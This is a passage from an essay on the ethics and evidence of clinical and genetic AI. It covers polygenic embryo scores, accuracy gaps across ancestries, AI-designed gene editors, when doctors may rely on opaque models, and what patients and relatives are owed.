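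An average gain also does not mean that parents can identify the cleverest embryo. If the 19 per cent figure is right and half of the variation in IQ is genetic, the sibling with the higher genetic score would have the higher IQ in only slightly more than six out of ten pairs. In September 2026, the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's watchdog, recommended that Nucleus stop implying that its service can accurately determine which embryo will be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal.

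Herasight examined five Nucleus customer reports dated up to June 2025 and found that one score, for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, used only 12 variants, far too few for such a condition. That criticism predates Origin and Vitruvian and may not apply to them.

### The dispute over parental choice

ASRM concluded that clinics should not offer polygenic screening to patients for now, and that a research ethics board should supervise any study of it. It rejects selection for traits such as height or intelligence. ESHRE, the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology, agrees with Europe's human genetics society that polygenic screening is unproven and unethical. ESHRE accepts that the scores can identify groups at risk but considers predictions for individuals highly unreliable. It does not rule out future benefits for some patients. According to ASRM, the American College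 of Medical Genetics and Genomics also considers clinical use premature.

One argument for letting parents choose begins with the need for somebody to pick an embryo. Clinics usually pick by appearance, which reveals nothing about the risk of diabetes at 50. A couple who already have several healthy embryos lose little by ranking them with a weak but valid score, and they need not discard any. Parents also make many decisions for their children on worse evidence. The philosopher Julian Savulescu has argued since 2001 that parents have a moral reason to select the child likely to have the best life, but he also co-wrote a 2022 article that called polygenic scores for embryos "not ready for prime time".

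ASRM agrees that people's choices deserve respect, but argues that autonomy cannot justify offering a technology with unproven benefits. Couples may go through extra IVF cycles in search of a better score, or reject embryos that were their best chance of a baby. A low score may also falsely reassure a family. Ilic (2026), in *Embryo testing*, observes that technology now provides more information about embryos than is clinically useful. Martschenko and Trejo worry more about what happens if the scores improve, because only wealthy families could afford them and existing inequalities would become partly genetic.

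The case for using the scores depends largely on whether the couple need IVF anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that the scores, if used at all, would supplement established testing when several embryos remain. That seems defensible if the couple know how small the benefit is. IVF is much harder to justify for a fertile couple whose child's risk of heart disease would fall from 8.3 to 7.9 per cent.

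### Unequal accuracy across ancestries

Researchers built these scores mostly from the DNA of people with European ancestry. Many variants in a score predict disease only because people tend to inherit them together with a nearby variant that causes it. These inheritance patterns differ between populations, so a variant that is a good marker in Britain may be a poor one in Nigeria.

Privé and colleagues measured the loss in 2022 with 245 scores built from UK Biobank data. On average, the scores explained about 65 per cent as much variance in people of Indian ancestry as in people of north-western European ancestry. The figure was 49 per cent for people of Chinese ancestry and 18 per cent for people of Nigerian ancestry. Klausner and colleagues' calculator uses these results to adjust its predictions. In the earlier example, the gain from five embryos would fall from 0.26 to about 0.18 standard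 deviations for a Chinese couple and 0.11 for a Nigerian couple.

Newer methods have reduced, but not eliminated, the difference in how well scores perform across ancestries. Herasight estimates that if both parents have type 2 diabetes, screening ten embryos would lower their child's risk by 12 to 20 percentage points, depending on ancestry. It acknowledges that its scores still perform less well in African populations.

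A doctor reviewing one couple's report cannot tell from it whether the prediction is less accurate for people of their ancestry. The report gives the same kind of number for everyone, so an embryo at the 12th percentile of risk looks equally promising whatever the parents' ancestry. Finding a difference in accuracy requires comparing predictions with outcomes separately for each ancestry group. The doctor can ask the company for those comparisons, but parents of mixed ancestry may not fit any of the groups.

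Diagnosis has a similar problem. İlgen, Tolias and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics*, note that the databases laboratories use to interpret variants have important gaps for underrepresented populations. A variant that is rare in Europe may be common among healthy people in West Africa, which would be good evidence that it is harmless. If the database includes few West Africans, the laboratory lacks that evidence and reports a variant of uncertain significance (VUS).

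In *Rates and Classification of Variants of Uncertain Significance in Hereditary Disease Genetic Testing*, Chen, Facio and colleagues (2023) examined the results of about 1.7 million people and found that 41 per cent had at least one variant of uncertain significance (VUS). People who were not white Europeans had more of them for each gene tested. An analyst cannot tell from a single VUS report whether the evidence is ambiguous or too few people like the patient have been studied, but can get some idea by checking how many people of the patient's ancestry are in the database.

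### Gene editors designed by AI

Laboratories can test some products of opaque models before any patient depends on them. A CRISPR gene editor uses a short piece of RNA to guide a DNA-cutting protein, usually from bacteria, to a matching sequence. Ruffolo and colleagues (2025), in *Design of highly functional genome editors by modelling CRISPR–Cas sequences*, trained language models on natural CRISPR proteins and used the models to generate new ones. One of these, OpenCRISPR-1, differs from the most widely used natural protein at about 400 positions.

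Nobody can explain why the model chose those 400 changes, but the researchers could test the protein without an explanation. They made it, put it into human cells and sequenced the DNA to see how often it cut the target and how often it cut elsewhere. It performed about as well as the natural protein or better. These tests measure what the protein does, so they would be equally convincing if a chemist had designed it by hand.

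Such tests can still miss rare errors. Suppose that an assay cannot detect an unintended cut if it occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 cells, and that a patient receives 100 million edited cells. As many as 100,000 of them could carry an undetected cut, and a single cell can start a cancer. Standard assays also read only a short stretch of DNA around each cut, so they can miss the loss of a much longer piece.

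The patient's DNA may also differ from the DNA used in the test. *Human genetic diversity alters off-target outcomes of therapeutic gene editing* (Cancellieri et al., 2023) reports on a guide RNA used to treat sickle cell disease, paired with a natural cutting protein. A variant carried mainly by people of African ancestry created an additional site where the editor could cut. Sickle cell disease is most common in people of African ancestry, so a laboratory that searched only the standard reference sequence would miss a risk to the patients it meant to treat.

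Tests on cells in a dish cannot show how a person's immune system will react to a protein unlike any in nature, or whether an edited cell will turn cancerous years later. The US Food and Drug Administration advises developers to follow patients for up to 15 years after gene editing. A child treated at age ten would be 25 when that period ended, much younger than most people are when they develop cancer.

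## Is it right to rely on a system that is accurate but cannot be explained?

The researchers who tested OpenCRISPR-1 could measure where it cut DNA without knowing why a language model had designed it that way. Some philosophers argue that doctors may likewise rely on a diagnostic system that careful tests show is usually right, even if nobody can explain its answers. Others reply that doctors also need reasons for a diagnosis, which good test results do not supply.

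### The case for relying on tested accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London made an influential case for reliance in 2019. In outline, it runs:

1. Doctors may use a treatment without knowing how it works, provided that good tests show it does work.
2. Tests can also show how accurate an opaque system is at a particular task.
3. For some tasks, an opaque system is more accurate than any doctor or simpler program.
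4. A less accurate method harms patients, because it misses diseases or leads to needless tests and treatment.

Doctors may therefore rely on the opaque system for those tasks. Anyone who prefers a less accurate method has to show that its other benefits to patients make up for the lower accuracy.

Doctors already use many treatments that nobody fully understands. London, who defends opaque AI, gives the example of lithium, which has stabilised patients' moods for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. Hatherley and colleagues accept this example, even though they criticise London and defend interpretable systems. Other defenders of opaque AI add that doctors' reasoning is opaque too. An experienced doctor may sense that a patient is seriously ill without knowing which signs prompted that impression.

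Doctors have also made mistakes by trusting plausible explanations. For decades, surgeons preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer, on the theory that removing more tissue would stop the cancer from coming back. Many women had this drastic surgery before clinical trials properly tested the theory and showed that it was false.

However, London's argument covers only the task on which the system was tested. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia well but rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, so fewer of them died. The rating was correct for patients who received that care, but a hospital that used it to decide who could safely go home would have put asthma patients in danger.

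### Reliability as a reason for belief

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) explain why a system's record of accuracy could give a doctor reason to believe an answer she cannot follow. They draw on reliabilism, the theory that a person has good reason to hold a belief if it comes from a process that usually produces true ones. Most people cannot explain how a digital thermometer works, but they have good reason to believe its reading if such thermometers are usually right.

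Their example is an imaginary system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Hospital staff may believe that a dose is correct because the system usually gets doses right. Four kinds of evidence can support that claim:

- developers have compared the system's outputs with known solutions and with experimental data;
- they have checked that its results do not depend on arbitrary choices in the model;
- it has a history of successes and failures in use;
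- experts have judged the system and its results.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations could replace this evidence. A program that explains an opaque model is often opaque itself, so users would need a reason to trust the explanation, and a second explanatory program would raise the same problem. This is a good objection to explanations from a separate program, but it does not apply to a model simple enough for people to follow directly. Durán and Jongsma also waver on transparency, first saying that trust does not require it and later calling it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

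A harder problem for reliabilism is deciding which record counts. AlphaMissense was wrong about most of the *IRF6* variants that researchers tested. A geneticist with a new *IRF6* variant has good reason to believe the program's score based on its average accuracy, but poor reason based on its accuracy in that gene. Philosophers call this the generality problem and have no agreed solution, but a laboratory can use the narrowest group of similar cases that is still large enough to give a dependable measure of accuracy.

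Reliabilism also doesn't specify how reliable a system must be. The definition Durán and Jongsma adopt requires only that a reliable system be more likely to give trustworthy results than an unreliable one that has been lucky so far. A hospital still has to choose a standard, which should be stricter for chemotherapy doses than for appointment reminders.

### Is an opaque model like a drug?

A doctor who prescribes lithium knows why she is giving it to this patient, even though nobody is sure how it works. He has bipolar disorder, and studies have shown that lithium helps people who have it. If an opaque system recommends a treatment, she may not know why it chose that treatment for this patient. Such a system is more like a blood test that detects a disease for unknown reasons, which doctors could reasonably use if studies showed how often it was right. The comparison with lithium therefore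 supports opaque diagnosis better than opaque treatment advice.

Unlike a drug, which is one fixed substance, a model gives a new output for each patient. Researchers can still study the accuracy of the model rather than of each output, as they do with blood tests, which also give each patient a new result. They can also run a trial in which only some clinicians have access to the model, as Agweyu and colleagues did in Kenya.

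It is hard to know whether the next patient is enough like the patients in the trial. Doctors have some idea of who will react differently to a drug, such as people with kidney failure. It is much harder to predict what will make a neural network fail, and the cause could be as trivial as a new brand of scanner. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. Tests at several hospitals would reveal some of these differences, but other hospitals would still need to run their own.

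Updates weaken the analogy with drugs most. If a manufacturer changed a drug's chemical structure, it would have to test the result as a new drug, but a software company can replace a model overnight and keep the name. The Kenyan trial tested GPT-4o in 2025, and OpenAI had released newer models by the time the results appeared. A newer model will probably be better on average, but it may make mistakes that the old one did not. A hospital could keep using the version from the trial, though it would miss improvements, or it could test each new version on a set of past cases before adopting it. If it does neither, it cannot cite the trial as evidence for the system it now uses.

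### Is an opaque model like an expert?

Patients rely on experts every day without understanding their reasoning. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, suggests that doctors and patients could rely on opaque AI in a similar way. The idea builds on the philosopher John Hardwig's 1985 argument that a layperson can have good reason to believe an expert without being able to carry out the expert's inquiry or judge the evidence.

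Ross adapts Hardwig's conditions to AI. Opaque AI may be acceptable for a serious decision if:

- neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the same scale;
- no transparent model could realistically do it;
- nobody can explain the opaque model in the time available.

The benefits must also outweigh both the harm a failure would cause and the harm of leaving the task undone. Ross says that many current uses of opaque AI may not meet these demanding conditions. AlphaGenome probably meets the first two, since no geneticist could do its work by hand. A program that predicts hospital readmissions from a dozen measurements probably does not, because a simple checklist might do nearly as well.

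Patients' trust in doctors also depends on institutions. Medical schools award degrees, boards certify specialists and regulators can take away a licence. Ross acknowledges that an equivalent for AI is harder to find, partly because these institutions earned trust over a long period. She tentatively suggests that epochs, the passes that a network makes through its training data, could stand in for years of experience. This seems a poor substitute, because going through the same examples a thousand times does not show how a network will perform on new patients in a clinic.

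Exams are also weaker evidence of a model's competence than of a doctor's. Examiners can ask a doctor only a few hundred questions because someone who answers them well can usually also do ordinary things the exam does not test, such as noticing that two patients' results have been swapped. A language model may have seen the questions in training, and it can do well on difficult cases and still make mistakes that no doctor would make.

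A patient cannot follow a cardiologist's reasoning, but the people who certify cardiologists can, because they share the same training. They can ask a cardiologist to defend a diagnosis and judge whether her reasons are good. No one can follow how a deep network reaches its outputs, so its certifiers can only test those outputs and judge it by its record.

Sanctioning an AI program achieves some of what sanctioning a doctor does. Taking away a doctor's licence warns the public, and the threat of losing it gives doctors a reason to be careful. A regulator can withdraw a program from use, which warns the public just as well. The threat of withdrawal can make a company more careful about what it sells, but it does not affect how the model handles the next patient.

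Ross also notes that laypeople have better grounds for trust when many independent experts agree. She proposes developing several opaque models with different designs and training data, and checking whether they agree. This is a good idea, but independence is hard to achieve in genetics, where developers use many of the same databases. Agreement can also be weak evidence, as ClinGen found when it tested the old practice of requiring several predictors to agree.

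### What doctors lose without reasons

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, describe a doctor who plans one treatment and then consults a transparent system, which recommends another. She sees that the recommendation depends partly on the patient's ethnicity, investigates, and learns of a genetic predisposition she had overlooked. She changes her mind for a reason she has checked herself. She might also have found that the system was wrong about the predisposition and kept to her plan.

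A clinician who disagrees with an opaque system has two bad options. She can keep to her own plan, knowing that the system is right more often than she is, or she can follow the system without knowing what was wrong with her judgement. Lim and colleagues think she may lose some of her integrity if she takes the second option. They cite the philosopher Bernard Williams, who argued that requiring people to act against their convictions alienates them from their own actions.

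The argument that a doctor compromises her integrity by following an opaque system over her own judgment is not very persuasive. A doctor who expects a normal result and then changes her mind because of a blood test is still acting on her convictions, because she believes the test is more reliable than her hunch. She can believe the same about an opaque system with a good record. She may still be uncomfortable following it, but that seems a weak reason to give a patient the treatment that is less likely to be right.

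Their point about learning is stronger. A doctor who receives only an answer does not find out what she overlooked, so she may overlook it again. Researchers can also learn from a system's reasons. Lim and colleagues cite a model of cardiac arrest patients that linked creatinine, a substance doctors measure to check the kidneys, with how patients fared on a form of life support. This led to a new score for deciding who should receive the treatment. Such benefits go mostly to later patients, so a hospital might have to weigh them against better accuracy for its current patients.

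Lim and colleagues consider transparency one advantage among others for doctors, not a requirement. They argue that greater accuracy can outweigh it, and that it matters less in an emergency because there is no time to examine reasons. Their argument requires explanations that closely match how the system works. They take no position on whether such explanations are possible for the most accurate models, and the tests of heat maps and reasoning traces described earlier give reason to doubt it.

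Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, object that accuracy does not make a system an authority that doctors should defer to. They follow Dylan Popowicz, who argues that doctors have authority because they know how to use a good method of inquiry. On their account, medicine uses that method to find causes, while machine learning finds correlations that may hold only in the data it was trained on. They reply to London that medical researchers keep trying to explain unexplained treatments, so such treatments do not show that medicine can do without explanations.

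That is a fair reply, but it does not show that doctors should refuse to believe an accurate system. A correlation can be a reliable sign that a mole is cancerous, which is what a diagnosis needs. Judging whether a treatment will help requires knowing what the treatment would cause, and the pneumonia network could have misled a hospital on that question. Even then, a randomised trial can show that a treatment works without showing how. Kerasidou and Kerasidou themselves accept medical AI as a useful tool, and doctors often believe a tool's results without regarding it as an authority.

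Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, argues that validation may be enough to justify relying on an AI system for some decisions, but not for those that a doctor should make together with the patient, such as whether to remove both breasts. In such cases, Holm argues, the doctor has to be able to say why the system favours one option. Durán and Jongsma disagree. They think the doctor needs to explain what each treatment would mean for the patient rather than how the algorithm works.

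### Would doctors make better use of a system they understand?

Patients benefit from an accurate system only if doctors use it well. Hatherley and colleagues argue that a less accurate system that doctors understand might therefore do more good. People often reject a program's advice even when they have seen it perform well, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. This is more common among experts and people who have seen the program make a mistake, and when the program seems opaque.

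Suppose a doctor is right for 80 per cent of patients and an opaque system is right for 90 per cent. If she follows the system in half of their disagreements, chosen at random, she will be right for 85 per cent. Now suppose an interpretable system is right for only 87 per cent, but she trusts it enough to follow it in nine out of ten disagreements. She will then be right for just over 86 per cent, so the less accurate system helps her patients slightly more.

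These figures are invented, and Hatherley and colleagues present the effect only as a possibility. Clinical officers in the Kenyan trial usually did not fully follow even the most serious alerts, so accurate advice can go unused. But that system gave its advice in words, so opacity may not have been the main reason. The small study by Zhu and colleagues suggests that explanations do not guarantee better decisions. Training doctors to use an opaque system might also make them less averse to it without making it less accurate.

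London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because patients could die if doctors used the less accurate system. Hatherley and colleagues apply the phrase to a blanket preference for accuracy, which could also lead to deaths if doctors ignore or misunderstand an opaque system. Both sides reject only blanket preferences. London would accept a simpler model if there were good evidence that its other benefits made up for the loss of accuracy, and Hatherley and colleagues do not want to ban opaque systems. The remaining dispute is largely a question for trials that compare how patients fare when doctors use each kind of system.

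Sometimes there may be no need to choose between accuracy and explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that interpretable models can often match deep networks, especially on data such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. She thinks developers should have to show that no interpretable model is as accurate before anyone uses an opaque one for a serious decision. This seems reasonable for a risk score based on a few measurements. It would be harder to apply to a model of the whole genome, because nobody knows how good an interpretable alternative could become.

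### When the doctor and the system disagree

Two cardiologists who disagree can compare their reasons and may find that one of them misread a scan. Kerasidou and Kerasidou quote the philosophers Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens, who say that clinicians and algorithms may both seem to be experts but "reason in very distinct ways". If the algorithm is also opaque, the clinician cannot look for the point where their reasoning diverged, so she may be unable to tell whether she or the algorithm made the mistake. Lim and colleagues build on the work of Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel, who write that such a disagreement is "not resolved but merely decided in favour of one side".

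Even so, there are better and worse ways to decide. Suppose that a clinician and a system each judge whether patients have a certain disease. The clinician is right 80 per cent of the time and the system 90 per cent, and the mistakes of one are unrelated to the mistakes of the other. The figures here are the author's arithmetic. Among 1,000 patients, the results would be:

| | System right | System wrong |
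|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 720 | 80 |
| **Clinician wrong** | 180 | 20 |

The system and the clinician disagree about 260 patients, and the system is right about 180 of them, or 69 per cent. It would be right in two-thirds of disagreements if the two never made the same mistake, and in all of them if the clinician also made every mistake the system made. Someone who knew only the two accuracy figures should therefore side with the system, although the clinician could be right in up to a third of the disagreements.

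Usually, more information is available. In the next table, the system classifies a patient as having the disease and the clinician disagrees. Each is as accurate for sick patients as for healthy ones, and half of the patients have the disease unless noted otherwise. Each row adds one fact to these assumptions.

| What else is known | Chance that the system is right |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| The system is right about only 70% of patients like this one | 37% |
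| Only one in 100 such patients has the disease | 2% |
| A second clinician has independently ruled out the disease | 36% |
| The system gives a calibrated probability of 60% | 27% |
| The system gives a calibrated probability of 99% | 96% |

The rarity of the disease matters most. If only 10 of 1,000 patients are sick, the system will correctly identify nine of them but wrongly diagnose about 99 of the 990 healthy patients. When the clinician and the system disagree about a rare disease, whichever one rules it out should therefore usually prevail, even if the system is more accurate overall.

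The last two rows show why a system should report a probability rather than only "yes" or "no". A clinician who is right about 80 per cent of both sick and healthy patients rules out the disease four times as often in healthy patients as in sick ones. When she rules it out, the odds of disease are therefore divided by four. A probability of 60 per cent, or odds of 1.5 to 1, falls to odds of 0.375 to 1, or 27 per cent. This works only if her opinion adds something the system has not already taken into account. If she only read the same notes, her disagreement should count for less.

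She may also have information that the system lacks, for instance that the blood sample came from another patient. In that case she should overrule the system, however accurate it is on correct samples. If the system can use the missing information, such as a drug the patient took yesterday, she can enter it and run the system again.

When a doctor and an AI system disagree, the right treatment depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be, as well as on who is probably right. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that predicts a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would start antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects, and both groups could say that they were putting safety first. If doctors consider a missed infection nine times as bad as unnecessary treatment, they should treat any baby whose risk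 is above 10 per cent. If the system estimates the risk at 60 per cent and a doctor's doubts lower it to 27 per cent, she is probably right that the baby is not infected, but she should still give the antibiotics.

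## What are patients and relatives owed when no one can explain the result?

A doctor who gives a premature baby antibiotics because of an algorithm's risk estimate has to explain the treatment to the parents. If they ask why the estimate was 60 per cent, she cannot tell them. Whether she has failed them depends on what people need to know before they can properly agree to a treatment.

### What informed consent requires

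*The Right to Explanation in AI* sets out that in Quebec, for example, a doctor must tell the patient about the nature of an intervention, the alternatives and the important risks, taking the patient's circumstances into account. These duties do not require the doctor to explain how the treatment works in the body.

Suppose an opaque system recommends removing part of a man's lung. The surgeon can describe the operation, its usual complications and the alternatives without knowing anything about the system, but she cannot say why it recommended the operation for him. Without good studies of the system, she also cannot say how often it is wrong about people like him. The error rate matters more for consent than the explanation does, because a mistaken recommendation is one of the risks he is accepting.

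Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on whether medical AI must be explainable. They conclude that consent does not require knowing mechanisms. Doctors already diagnose some diseases that have no known cause, and diagnose others by exclusion. Blackman and Veerapen found nobody who thought this made consent impossible.

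Comparing an opaque AI result to a diagnosis by exclusion is helpful but imperfect. A doctor who diagnoses by exclusion can list the diseases she ruled out and the test that ruled out each one, so the patient can ask whether she has considered another. An opaque result comes with no comparable list for him to question.

### Chan's argument for explanation

Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that a doctor who cannot explain a decision gives worse care even if the decision is right. Some patients deny an upsetting diagnosis because they lack information, and an explanation can remove doubts that would keep them from effective treatment. Explaining also treats patients with dignity by giving them some understanding of what is happening to them. The doctor also has to help the patient choose among treatments and later encourage him to continue despite side effects.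 Chan cites evidence that patients are more likely to keep to a treatment if their doctor has answered all their questions.

He allows two exceptions. A doctor may use an opaque system as a "co-pilot" if she can confirm its suggestion independently, as a writer confirms a spellchecker's correction. She may also use a system she cannot check when the patient is in a desperate situation, has little to lose, and consents.

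Blackman and Veerapen's best reply is that a doctor who has other grounds for a treatment can explain those to the patient. A doctor who has none could not judge the system's explanation either, they argue, so she would be relying on its record in any case. This second point overlooks that a patient may be able to spot an error in part of an explanation. If he learned that the system had counted a stroke he never had, he could rightly object, even if neither he nor his doctor could judge the rest.

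Still, much of what Chan wants doctors to explain does not depend on the system's reasoning. A doctor can tell a patient what disease he has, which findings support the diagnosis, how often the system is right and what the treatment will do. That is probably most of what many frightened patients want to know.

Chan's rule also restricts the autonomy it is meant to protect. Some patients would rather have an accurate recommendation that nobody can explain than a less accurate one that their doctor can explain. Under his rule, they could not choose the more accurate one unless they were desperate. Yet Chan suggests that a doctor who disagrees with a system could tell the patient about the disagreement, explain that the system is opaque and let him decide. It is hard to see why he should lose that choice when the doctor has no view. *Epistemic (in)justice, social identity and the Black Box problem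 in patient care* argues that patients should always decide whether and how advanced AI is used in their care. But they have a real choice only if there is a reasonable alternative.

### Value judgements hidden in a ranking

Shared decision-making goes beyond consent, because doctor and patient compare the options together and agree on one that suits the patient's values. Gundersen and Bærøe (2022), in *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, derive four duties from this ideal. The doctor must understand the patient's condition and options, rely on evidence she has reason to trust, understand the benefits and risks, and discuss all this with the patient in terms he can follow. They argue that opacity undermines all four. Chan, citing the philosophers Bjerring and Busch, raises a similar worry that a doctor using an opaque system cannot give patients substantive advice about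 which treatment to choose.

A good track record gives the doctor reason to trust the evidence and some idea of the risks, but not whether the recommendation suits the patient's aims. McDougall's *Computer knows best?* (2019) examines this problem in Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how long patients were likely to survive without the disease. Patients differ in how much suffering they will accept for a longer life. If they aren't told what the ranking prioritises, they may mistake a value judgement for a medical fact. McDougall fears a return to paternalism and calls for "value-flexible" systems that respond to each patient's goals.

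Local medical customs can affect a ranking in the same way. De Boer and Kudina (2022), in *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?*, report that oncologists in Taiwan found Watson biased towards American prescribing. Taiwanese patients often receive lower doses to limit side effects.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a teacher has throat cancer. Surgery would give her an expected six more years but remove her voice box, while radiotherapy would give her five and probably save her voice. A system that ranks treatments by survival puts surgery first. If she values a year without her voice at 90 per cent of a year with it, surgery is worth 5.4 years to her and the ranking suits her. If she values it at 70 per cent, surgery is worth 4.2 years and she should prefer radiotherapy. The two treatments are equal at about 83 per cent.

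A doctor can help a patient choose between treatments without seeing inside the AI system, provided that the system estimates separately, for each treatment, her chances of surviving and of keeping her voice. An opaque system can give those estimates. A transparent system that ranked treatments only by survival would serve her just as badly as an opaque one that did the same.

Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, think that even a value-flexible system may not be enough. They imagine Alice, who has advanced cancer and wants to live another six months to see a milestone in her granddaughter's life. A system designed to maximise quality-adjusted life-years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year, recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy. The system might have predicted that chemotherapy would cause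 severe pain, or that Alice would die before the milestone even with chemotherapy. Either prediction could change her mind, but her doctor cannot tell whether the recommendation was based on one of them.

They also point out that it is hard to program in every milestone that matters to someone. In their view, a patient should be able to see for herself why a treatment fits her values. It is not enough for a doctor who has known her for thirty years to just ask for her trust, even if he is right. Separate estimates of survival and pain would answer most of Alice's questions, and she and her doctor could then work out what the estimates mean for her. They would not help with outcomes missing from the training data, such as whether she would be well enough to enjoy the day.

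### Should doctors tell patients that they used AI?

In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 28 participants (66.7 per cent) said it was important or very important that their care team tell them about every use of AI. In the focus groups, some cared about AI in surgery, diagnosis and monitoring but not in scheduling. One wanted to know whom to contact if something went wrong.

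Other patients care less. One participant in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* compared AI to a plumber's tools, which he would never ask about, though another wanted to know if AI had influenced his doctor's opinion.

Professionals also disagree about disclosure. Of the 18 radiologists interviewed for *From resistance to reliance*, ten thought patients should be informed and able to consent, and five saw no need for disclosure if a radiologist reviewed the results. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also need permission for each type of suture. That comparison fails when AI shapes the diagnosis, because the choice of suture does not affect whether the patient needs the operation.

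There is less evidence about how disclosure affects trust. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* found that telling patients AI was used to write a message did not greatly reduce their satisfaction with it. They preferred the shortest notice, which said that the doctor had written the message "with the support of automated tools". That wording is easy to read, but a patient could reasonably think "automated tools" meant a spellchecker.

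What doctors disclose about an AI system may matter more than their use of it. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 US adults to choose between imaginary visits in which AI diagnosed a rash. Each person compared six pairs of visits with randomly varied features.

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Increase in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
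|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
| AI trained on representative US data | No information about the data | 11.9 |
| Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration | No approval | 11.1 |
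| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | 7.8 |

Respondents cared about accuracy at least as much as about having a clinician in the room. Their reactions to warnings varied. They were no less likely to choose the AI when told that its training data came disproportionately from white, male and wealthy people than when told nothing about the data. Disclosing a bias may therefore do little to protect patients from it. Every visit in the experiment involved AI, so the results do not show how many people would have preferred to avoid it.

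A sensible rule would be to tell patients when an AI output substantially affected their diagnosis or treatment, especially if nobody has confirmed it independently. They can then ask for another test or a second opinion. The doctor should use plain words and not assume that patients already know about such systems. *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* reports a survey of 313 patients at a US safety-net hospital, which serves many people with little access to other care. Only 43 per cent had heard of AI for diagnosis, but the response rate was 5 per cent, so the true figure could be quite different.

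### Results that concern relatives

A genetic result can reveal something about people who never agreed to a test. If a woman inherited a harmful variant in a breast cancer gene, each of her children and full siblings has about a one-in-two chance of carrying it too. Doctors usually keep her result confidential and encourage her to tell her family.

Patients sometimes refuse to let doctors tell their relatives about a genetic diagnosis. In 2020, the English High Court ruled on the case of a man with Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited brain disease, who had not wanted his pregnant daughter to know. The court held that his doctors had a duty to weigh her interest in being told against his confidentiality, but found that they had not breached that duty.

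The case for overriding a patient's wishes is weaker when the result is less certain. A test for Huntington's disease is very accurate, whereas about one in ten variants at the threshold for "likely pathogenic" is harmless. If a variant is wrongly classified as harmful, a sister who carries it might have needless surgery, and a sister who doesn't might give up extra screening even though the family's cancers have another cause that the laboratory has not found. Relatives therefore need to know how strong the evidence is and whether much of it came from a program.

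Some people do not want to know their genetic risks, particularly for diseases that doctors cannot prevent. This wish can be hard to respect when a relative gets tested. If a man whose grandfather had Huntington's disease tests positive for the variant that causes it, the parent between them almost certainly carries it too.

Years after a test, a laboratory can use a new model to rescore stored DNA data and find a risk that nobody was looking for. If the clinic then writes to ask whether the patient wants to hear about a new finding, she learns that there is one. Clinics should therefore ask patients before the first test which kinds of later findings they want to hear about, and let them change their answers.

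### A variant upgraded after surgery was declined

In a hypothetical case, a 38-year-old woman has a missense variant in a breast cancer gene. The variant gets two points toward being classified as disease-causing for its AlphaMissense score, two for her family history and one for its rarity. The total of five makes it a variant of uncertain significance. Her doctor tells her only that the result is uncertain, and she declines to have her breasts removed.

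Three years later, the laboratory adopts thresholds calibrated for this gene, and the same score now earns three points. The total rises to six, so the laboratory reclassifies the variant as likely pathogenic, although her DNA and family history have not changed.

With the standard 10 per cent prior, the probability that the variant causes disease has risen from 81 to 90 per cent. Suppose the lifetime risk of breast cancer is 70 per cent for women with a harmful variant in this gene and 12 per cent for other women. By the author's arithmetic, her estimated risk has then risen from about 59 to 64 per cent, a much smaller change than the new label suggests.

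She made a reasonable decision with the information she had, but the word "uncertain" didn't convey the high probability that the variant was harmful. Doctors have good reason not to operate on the basis of a VUS, since most VUSs that laboratories later reclassify turn out to be harmless. But her doctor could have told her that hers was near the top of the probability range for a VUS, and offered closer screening while they waited for better evidence.

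The laboratory knows about the change, but often only the clinic has her address, so the laboratory should now notify the clinic and the clinic should contact her. They cannot do this for every small change in a score, but it seems fair to require it when the new class would change the care that doctors offer, as it does here.

The patient should be told that the laboratory changed its method, how far the probability moved, and that another update could move it back. Because surgery is irreversible, she has good reason to ask for evidence that does not come from the program before she decides to have it. She should be told even if she has already developed cancer, because the result may affect her treatment and her relatives may still be able to act on it.

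### Can patients insist on a human, or refuse one?

Patients have a strong claim to discuss a serious result with a person, even if that person is worse than the system at diagnosis. In *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death*, patients at risk saw AI as more objective than doctors. They still wanted a doctor to judge whether the system was reliable and to help them understand how an implanted defibrillator would fit into their lives.

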